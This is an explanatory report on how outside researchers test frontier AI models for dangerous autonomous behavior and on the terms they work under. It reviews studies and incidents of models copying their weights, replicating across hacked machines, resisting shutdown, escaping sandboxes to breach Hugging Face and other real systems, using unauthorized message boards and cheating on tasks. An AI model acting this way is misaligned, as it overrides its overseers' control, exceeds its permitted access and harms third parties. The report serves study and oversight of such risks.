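# Norms for Outside Researchers Who Test Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Autonomous Behavior

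## What is outside testing for dangerous autonomous behavior?

In outside testing for dangerous autonomous behavior, people who do not work for an AI company study whether its most capable models can escape human control and whether they would. Testers look for models that copy themselves to other computers, resist shutdown, or break into systems that nobody asked them to enter. AI companies run such tests too, but a company with a model to sell has a stake in the result, and its staff may all miss the same things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons for giving outsiders access to the models.

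An outside tester is anyone who tests a model without working for its developer, whether or not the developer invited the test. A realistic test has to give the model a chance to misbehave. For example, a tester who wants to learn whether a model can break into a server has to let it try. The attempt may violate the developer's terms of use or the law, or it may reach a machine whose owner doesn't know about the test.

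### Models, agents and test environments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. It consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Most leading American developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Customers reach these closed models through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own program send requests and receive the model's answers. The developer can watch this traffic, filter it, and close a customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*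 (2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it take actions over many steps. For example, when someone asks it to repair a program, the model writes a command, software runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This can go on for hundreds of steps with no person involved.

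The software that runs this loop is the harness, also called a scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the harness as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions and the code that passes the model's commands to its tools. A good harness can greatly improve an agent's performance. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, compared results on a public set of software engineering problems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best harnesses of late 2024 increased average success by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal harness.

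A model may fail a test because of a poor harness rather than a lack of capability. Testers try to avoid this through elicitation, which means designing prompts, tools and settings to bring out behavior the model may be capable of. Weak elicitation leads to false negatives, where the test misses a dangerous capability. Heavy elicitation invites the complaint that the tester's setup produced the behavior.

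Researchers normally run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it. A typical sandbox has dummy servers for the agent to attack and limited or no internet access.

### Self-exfiltration and autonomous replication

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the systems where its developer intends to keep them. Autonomous replication means that an agent sets up working copies of a model on other machines without human help. People often treat the two as the same thing. They can occur together, but either can occur without the other.

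Suppose a company runs a closed model as a coding agent on its own servers. If the agent finds the file that holds its weights and uploads it to a storage account elsewhere, that is self-exfiltration, even if nobody ever runs the copy. If the agent cannot reach its own weights but gets into a server outside the company, installs a freely available open-weight model there, and starts that model with a copy of the agent's instructions, that is autonomous replication, even though no company secrets have leaked. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which closed models did much the same on instruction, using an open model's weights.

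In an essay quoted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike offers the rule of thumb that a developer controls a model while it runs on the developer's servers. If the model escaped, the developer would have to ask the owners of other machines for help, and they might not answer. Leike thinks exfiltration is probably impossible to reverse, because copies are easy to make and hard to track down.

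The amount of damage an escape would cause is less clear. Leike expected an escaped model to fall behind newer ones and perhaps to pay its cloud computing bills through crime, which would be harmful but not necessarily catastrophic. That guess depends on the model's other abilities, and a model able to escape tight security would presumably be good at many other things.

### Capability and propensity

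A model's capability is what it can do when someone tells it to and gives it the means. Its propensity is how likely it is to do the same thing without being asked, usually while working on some other task. A model could be very capable of doing something and still be unlikely to do it unasked.

UK AISI tested models on 11 tasks that an agent would have to master to replicate itself, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks were simplified, and models did worse on the later stages of replication, such as keeping a copy running. Over the same period, UK AISI had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

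Measuring propensity takes a different kind of experiment. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned the agent against using the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool then kept returning errors while the researchers added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and counted how often the agent used the harmful tool. Because the tools were simulated, they could do no real harm, and the agent needed no special skill to use them. The test could therefore show whether a model would choose to launch a cyberattack, even if it could never carry one out unaided.

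The result is a rate that changes with the test conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini model chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name made the harm obvious, and in 59.3% when the researchers gave the same tool an innocent name but left the warning in place. It therefore makes little sense to quote a model's propensity without stating the conditions that produced it.

"Unasked" is also a matter of degree. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a test in which its o1 model found memos, apparently from its developers, describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. According to the passage that Willison quotes in *openai o1 system card*, the model tried to copy what it took to be its weights in 2% of cases. Nobody had told it to do this, but someone had written memos that could prompt it.

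The distinction between capability and propensity tests matters for the rules because the two create different problems. In a capability test, the tester tells the model to attack something. That instruction may breach the developer's terms, so the tester may need the developer's permission first. Publishing the prompts and tools that worked could also help a real attacker. In a propensity test, the tester may have asked for nothing objectionable, but the agent may still do something unexpected, since the tester cannot list in advance everything it might access or change.

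The two kinds of finding also matter to different people. People who defend a certain kind of server need to know if models of a certain strength can now break into it, whichever company made the models. A finding that one particular model does so unprompted mainly concerns its developer and the customers already running it as an agent.

### Four kinds of outside tester

What a tester can learn depends heavily on their access to the model, which Charnock and colleagues sort into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model.

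Invited evaluators work under an agreement with the developer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. This was more access than invited evaluators usually get. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In 2025, Apollo Research, which specializes in models that scheme against their overseers, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

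The newest arrangement is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's, including to the developer's systems and staff. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is debatable whether the pilot meets the definition of an embedded assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive.

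A government institute also tests models before release by arrangement with developers, but it answers to a government and focuses on national security. UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. It publishes trends but withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse, so other researchers cannot fully check its work.

An independent researcher may also test a model through an ordinary account, paying for access like any other customer. The researcher has no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of use and sees the model only after release, when the public already has access to any dangerous capability. The product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on requests may allow too few runs for reliable statistics. Automated filters or staff reading the logs may also have trouble telling the researcher from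 a criminal. However, the research is independent in that no developer chose the question.

The last kind of tester downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines. Nobody can cut off this researcher's account or limit the number of runs, and the researcher can inspect and alter the weights. UK AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. But no developer monitors the traffic, so the tester alone is responsible for containment. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so this work shows what frontier models could do some months earlier.

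An organization can belong to more than one of these groups. For its 2026 report, METR drew on tests of models that companies had shared with it privately and tests of publicly available models.

### Three practices from software security

People who look for flaws in ordinary software have faced similar questions for decades, and AI testing is usually modeled on three of their practices.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a penetration test as one in which authorized experts or AI systems simulate attacks on a computer system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them. Written rules of engagement set out what the testers may access, how and when they may do so, and at what point they must stop.

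A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. Many programs add a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue or report a researcher who acts in good faith within the stated rules.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it first, and publishes after an agreed or announced delay. The delay protects users while the company fixes the flaw, and a firm end date keeps the company from putting off the fix indefinitely.

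AI developers have begun to borrow from these practices. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, for example, include time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But the practices fit AI models imperfectly. Another researcher can usually confirm a software flaw by repeating a few steps, whereas a finding about a model is often a tendency with a probability attached. At o1's rate of 2%, someone who ran the same test 50 times would have a better than one in three chance of never seeing the behavior. There may also be no patch, because no faulty line of code causes the tendency, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. A finding may also involve more than one company. Sehwag and colleagues tested models from several developers, and every model chose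 harmful tools more often under pressure. Finally, a flaw in a web server does nothing until somebody exploits it, but an agent under test can act on the world by itself. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes one such incident, in which OpenAI's models left a sandbox uninstructed and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

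## What have outside testers found, and how much did their setups produce it?

The break-in at Hugging Face was unplanned, but outside testers can't wait for accidents, so they build situations in which a model could escape and see what it does. Several teams have watched agents install working copies of a model on machines the agents had just hacked, and others have seen models carry on after an announced shutdown. In every case, the testers supplied part of what the model needed, such as a direct order, a badly protected target, or a reason to resist. How much a result means therefore depends on how much the testers supplied.

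### Palisade's replication study

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models, published a study in which the basic experiment ran an agent in one isolated environment that could reach a second over a closed network. The second environment stood in for a stranger's server and ran a web application that the researchers had written with a single security hole. One prompt told the agent to break in, find the login details stored there, and set up a working copy of a model. Nobody helped after that, and the harness approved every command. The researchers reported how far each model got at every step and counted an attempt as a success when the copy answered requests.

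The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. The researchers instead put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the first machine, and the closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, copied those. The Decoder wrote that the researchers "simulated replication" for these models.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
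|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their main figures. This makes sense for estimating what a model could do for a determined attacker, who would reword the request until the model complied, but it is less suited to describing how the model behaves. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those runs cuts its success rate from 33% to 15%. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none of the 114 against the second, and 78% at the third stage, which the researchers attributed to a target's name in the prompt.

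The study's design doesn't really support Air and colleagues' claim that Qwen3.6-27B, a free model that runs on a single GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models), "matches" the leading closed model GPT-5.4, though both scored 33%. GPT-5.4 had to move the roughly 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller files and could hand the copying to a second agent that started afresh. GPT-5.4 also had only 36 usable attempts, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

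The step-by-step counts are more informative than the totals. Every closed model in the study took full control of the target in over 90% of the runs it did not refuse. GPT-5, from August 2025, did so in 96% of them but never got a copy running. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, made 2 copies in 36 runs, Opus 4.5 made 6 in 37, and Opus 4.6 made 29 in 36. Since all three Claude models got in nearly every time, the improvement must have come from the copying, which mostly involves moving very large files and getting a server to start. Easy targets therefore help explain the high rates, but not how much they rose within a year.

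The copies could also attack other machines. On the closed network, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of the runs it didn't refuse at the second stage and 6% at the third. The researchers then rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian one. It broke into the American machine, installed itself there, and passed the prompt on. The American copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy to the Indian one, each time through a different security hole. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was running and able to continue when the researchers ended the experiment. They had configured each machine so that the same target name led to the next machine in line, so no copy had to find its own target. One successful chain also isn't enough to estimate how often such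 a chain would succeed.

In a minority of the successful runs, the agents downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. So an agent under explicit orders may still contact outside systems that were not part of the tester's plan.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who had no part in the study. Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, described the attack as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion steps, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called it "a worm with a planner attached". (A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer.) The article notes that the researchers had told the models to replicate and aimed them at deliberately weak systems. Watkins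 said the largest models need too much hardware to spread this way, and the experts expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

Air and colleagues dispute only some of this. They answer that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, and that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically need days to notice an intruder. But they list most of the critics' points themselves. Their targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and real web applications rarely expose such useful login details. They also did not test what they think is probably the main bottleneck outside the lab, finding servers that are both hackable and equipped with suitable GPUs. The two sides mostly agree about what happened. They disagree about the paper's closing sentence, "Autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical", which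 is true of the procedure they tested but easy to read as a much broader claim.

### Earlier tests with an order to replicate

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a similar announcement in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). The team built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and told each agent to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused.

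Each agent started in a folder that held its own program and weights, on a machine it already controlled, so it didn't have to break into anything. It had to get a second copy running beside the first. This was harder than it sounds for models of that time, and it could take more than 30 steps. In three trials the Llama agent failed to understand how to do it, for example by not seeing that the copy needed its own model server. One agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the server it was running on.

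The paper also describes an agent that avoided shutdown by copying itself. The researchers had added code, in the role of a bad actor, that detected the shutdown signal and sent the agent an instruction to replicate before it was shut down. The agent followed the instruction, so the test shows how a person could make an agent harder to shut down, but it isn't evidence that the agent had a preference against being shut down. Pan and colleagues also warned of an "AI species" whose members would collude against people, but these trials provide no evidence about that.

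The UK AI Security Institute took a more cautious approach with RepliBench in 2025. Air and colleagues describe a benchmark that splits replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copy running. On 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts meets it.

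RepliBench scores each task separately, so a model can do well without being able to complete the tasks in sequence. In Palisade's tests, for example, GPT-5 gained access nearly every time and obtained the weights in 20 runs, but failed to start a server in any of those 20. But separate scores can reveal progress that an end-to-end test would miss. On such a test, GPT-5 would have scored zero whether it failed at the first step or the last.

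### Tests without an order

Other experiments give the model a motive instead of an order. Apollo Research did this in its 2024 tests for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from overseers. According to Air and colleagues' summary, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when they learned they would be replaced. The o1 test with the planted memos also used a motive.

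It is hard to tell whether such a model is pursuing a goal or continuing a story whose next step is obvious from how the researchers set the scene. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed seven assessments of strategic deception and found that none of them settled the question. They still rated the evidence "weakly plausible", partly because several independent teams had seen similar behavior.

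A control group at least shows how much the test setup contributed to a model's behavior. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. One could conclude that the researchers produced the behavior, or equally that the wrong documents in a model's training data might produce it by accident.

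In Palisade's 2025 shutdown tests, Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions and announced a shutdown before the models had answered them all. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Nobody had told the models to resist, but they had a task to finish, and a model could treat that task as the more important instruction.

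When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. For those two, most of the resistance seems to have come from ambiguity about which instruction took priority. That doesn't explain Grok 4, which still resisted 72% of the time. The critique also notes that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Quoting only the top three would overstate how common resistance was, because they are the most extreme fifth of the sample.

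Some testers give an agent an ordinary task that it could complete by copying itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that has to keep an AI service responsive as demand changes. In a newer version, an automated process keeps scaling the service down to save resources, and the testers watch whether the agent copies itself in response. Air and colleagues report that in an earlier study with a similar setup, by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, over half of the models attempted replication under such pressure. But a competent human administrator would also start more copies of a service when demand rises. The copying becomes worrying only if the agent ignores a quota or an instruction not to spread, so a simple count of copies will overstate the problem.

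*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites work by Potter and colleagues in which models moved another model's weights, rather than their own, to a different server to keep the weights from being deleted. But the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous replication attempts in its tests up to 2025, so the positive results still depend on particular triggers.

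### Newer results

Palisade's agents knew the name of their target and faced one security hole at a time. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, made the search harder. Their team, mainly from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and planted common real-world weaknesses throughout. The agent had to work out what each machine was and how to get in.

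The worm was an agent that used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. Machines without a GPU could still host a copy of the agent program, which sent its prompts to a captured GPU machine. In 15 seven-day runs without human intervention, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 61.8%. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended.

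Much of this came from the harness. Small models had performed poorly in earlier tests, and Guan and colleagues suspected that the models lacked specialist knowledge more than reasoning ability. So they built a harness that broke the attack into phases and supplied relevant knowledge when the model needed it. Palisade, by contrast, had used general-purpose harnesses without tuning them. The 61.8% therefore reflects both the model and the harness. But an attacker could build a harness too, so someone defending a network has little reason to care how much each contributed.

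AI companies also run such tests on each other's models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic warned in October that small models might be months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices. In their main test, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, had to spread a model through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. In the fifth trial it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

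The Dispute Index reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, saw no hacking, agency or self-replication in these experiments and objected that the researchers had designed the setup to succeed. He has a point about self-replication. The model that spread had 8 billion weights, while GLM-5.2, which did the reasoning, stayed on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator of this kind would have no central point to shut off, but in this test that server was one. The devices also had an open connection that required no login, which is why the researchers call the result an upper bound. Their date assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate, in which case one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

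As of late 2026, an agent instructed to spread a model across a prepared network can do so, and it can do this with models that anyone can download. The newest closed models Palisade tested came out in February and March 2026, so its figures for closed models already describe an older generation. Opus 4.6 scored close to the top of the scale, so testers will need harder targets to tell stronger models apart.

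### Does an artificial setup make the result artificial?

Kurtzer's complaint applies to some degree to every experiment in which the agent is given an instruction. A tester who chooses a weak target, provides the tools and tells the agent what to do has removed most of the obstacles. The agent itself might contribute quite little, and people will still describe the result as a model replicating itself.

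The usual defense of these easy setups is that a capability test is meant to give the model every advantage. A model that fails under those conditions would very probably fail under harder ones, so an easy test can rule out a danger with little effort. GPT-5's failure to produce a working copy in 47 attempts is reassuring for this reason, though the untuned harness limits how much. A success is harder to interpret. It means that any remaining protection has to come from the obstacles the testers removed, so it matters how long each obstacle will last. One is the shortage of hackable servers with GPUs, and Guan and colleagues have already found a way to use machines without GPUs.

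I think — the reply also works better for some dangers than for others.

Air and colleagues distinguish between a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent and an agent that starts copying itself without being told to. Palisade's permissive setup is fairly realistic for deliberate attacks, because a criminal would order the agent to copy itself, pick weak targets and switch off the approval steps. For rogue agents, the open question is whether they would try at all, and the success rate of agents that were ordered to copy themselves doesn't measure that.

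The reply also doesn't help with tests of uninstructed behavior, where the setup is part of the finding. In those tests, it makes sense to change the setup and measure how the rate of the behavior changes, as Schlatter and colleagues did by adding one prompt. Without such a comparison, a reader can't tell whether the model would persist in the behavior or was confused by the setup.

Tests run under artificial conditions can also harm real organizations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the prompt had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.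 Perhaps they would have held back had they known the systems were real.

| What the testers do | What a positive result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Order a model to copy itself on a machine it already controls | The model can install and start its own software | Whether it could get onto anyone else's machine |
| Score each step of replication separately | Which of the necessary skills the model has | Whether it could carry out the whole sequence |
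| Order a model to hack a prepared machine and start a copy there | The whole sequence works against weak targets | Whether it could find targets, beat real defenses, or would try unasked |
| Order an agent to spread through a mixed network | The agent can adapt to unfamiliar machines | How much the model contributed and how much the harness |
| Threaten a model with replacement, without an order to escape | The model sometimes tries to escape under that threat | How often it would do so in ordinary use |
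| Announce a shutdown in the middle of a task | The model may carry on when instructions conflict | Whether it would defy a clear instruction, unless the testers add one |

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence as a whole by reviewing 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all of it, and had findings that would hold outside the lab. The two studies on autonomous replication had conflicting results, and the reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". Palisade's 2026 study was too late to be included and would presumably strengthen the evidence of capability. But none of the 19 studies scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the lab, and Palisade's study has the same weakness because of the targets it used.

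The most convincing test would release an agent onto normally defended machines whose owners didn't expect it, which no responsible researcher can do. Uuk and colleagues suspect that a high degree of realism may be unachievable for the most dangerous behaviors under responsible research practices. Testers can still add working defenses, unfamiliar targets and control conditions inside a closed network, but few experiments so far have had all of these.

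## What terms should an invited evaluator work under?

Invited evaluators have access to internal models, logs and staff that other outsiders never see, but only on terms the developer accepts. Except where a statute requires an audit, they have only the rights their agreement gives them. Penetration testers have worked under written terms for decades, and those terms cover most of what an AI evaluator has to negotiate.

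### What a penetration tester's authorization contains

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008, includes a template for rules of engagement. Under NIST's definition, these rules authorize testers to do what they describe without asking again. Testers need new permission for anything else.

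NIST wants at least two signatures, one from the leader of the test team and one from a senior manager of the organization under test, such as its chief information officer. Both confirm that they understand the scope and limits of the test. The scope lists the systems to be tested, normally by network address, and any that the testers must leave alone. The section on methods covers the kinds of testing allowed, whether the testers may install or change files on a target, and what they must do with those files afterwards. The schedule gives hours as well as dates, since a test that slows down a busy system does less harm in the evening.

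Much of the template covers what to do if something goes wrong. It lists contacts on both sides, including the people who handle security incidents. It also has conditions for halting the test, for example if the testers damage the network or a real attacker appears during the exercise, and a procedure for restarting it. The data-handling rules cover how testers store and send the data they collect and how they remove it from their own equipment. NIST also advises organizations to involve their lawyers before an intrusive test. The lawyers may add a limit on liability or a confidentiality agreement.

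Doing the same things without this document could be a crime, so the document has to come from someone with the power to permit the test, and it is not always obvious who that is.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two men who had entered the county courthouse at night. The men, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, worked for Coalfire, a company that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its security. They showed the deputies a letter of authorization from the state. The sheriff had them jailed anyway, because the building belonged to the county and, in his view, the state could not authorize a break-in there.

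Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Because the prosecution and the lawsuit both ended early, no court decided whether the state could give permission to enter a county building. But the case shows that testers with a genuine letter from their client can still face felony charges when someone else controls the building.

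Coalfire and the court administration also said afterwards that they had interpreted the scope differently, and the state had not expected anyone to force their way in. Clearer drafting could have prevented that misunderstanding, but it would not have answered the sheriff's objection, since the county had signed nothing.

### Who can authorize a test of an AI model?

An AI developer can let an evaluator attack its own model, sandbox and office network. It can't give permission on behalf of anyone else, so no signature from OpenAI could have authorized its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. A developer may also need consent from the cloud company whose machines it rents, or from customers whose conversations an evaluator would read. Within the company, a research team may invite an evaluator to see material that only the security or legal department can release. NIST's requirement of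 a senior signature helps with this internal problem, but it doesn't replace consent from outside parties.

Governments can also restrict an evaluator's access to models. The UK AI Security Institute usually tests frontier models before their public release. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new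 frontier model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House also wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the restriction, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Both the request and the reversal are known from press reports, which describe a request rather than a legal order. But the institute tests by arrangement with developers, so a request may be enough to keep it out. It could still test a model after release, like any other customer, but it could not warn anyone beforehand.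 An evaluator that depends on early access might want a term requiring the developer to disclose any government request to withhold a model.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, Anthropic, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee worked on site for three weeks and tested some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The engagement was a one-off for a fixed period, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

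METR gave Anthropic its full findings privately before publishing. The published account has redactions and describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem if Anthropic had declined to fix it. METR later used the work in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies in that report let METR publish it without their approval, though METR noted that some supporting context had been removed without a mark at each cut.

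Like the terms of a penetration test, these terms set a narrow subject and an agreed end date. Such limits suit a test of a particular system, but they are harder to set for an investigation into why a group of agents misbehaved, because the investigators don't know at the start which records they will need.

### The investigation at OpenAI

Such an investigation followed in July and August, after the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms in unusual detail. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Greenblatt was working under contract to METR. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and began that evening.

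The agreement limited them to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. They could ask, for example, which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six of the questions closely resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behavior.

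Everything else was out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The dates also excluded events that OpenAI had described publicly. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13.

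The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. The extra days made a great difference to the evidence. On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more after asking for broader data. In their second report to OpenAI, they warned that these transcripts probably covered a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and put the share at roughly 30%.

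On the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some overlapped with the earlier ones, and the total came to about 1,300. METR estimates that this final set captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. All the graphs in the published report and most of its analysis use this larger set, which the investigators would not have seen under the original two-day plan.

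They could also question OpenAI's staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model afterward and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Without access to the model, the investigators couldn't run the kind of control experiment that Palisade used for shutdown resistance. This matters most for OpenAI's own question about the benchmark, because many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. Running the same model on solvable tasks would show whether it still cheated, but the investigators could only read the existing records.

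METR took no payment, which is its standard policy for such assessments, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data, worth about $400,000. Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis at first, and the company gave the investigators a version without the filters.

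OpenAI had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work in general. Apart from that, it could redact any information that wasn't already public. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some numbers and details of method to protect its intellectual property. It sent several rounds of comments on the drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They published on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen in advance.

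### Was the OpenAI investigation independent?

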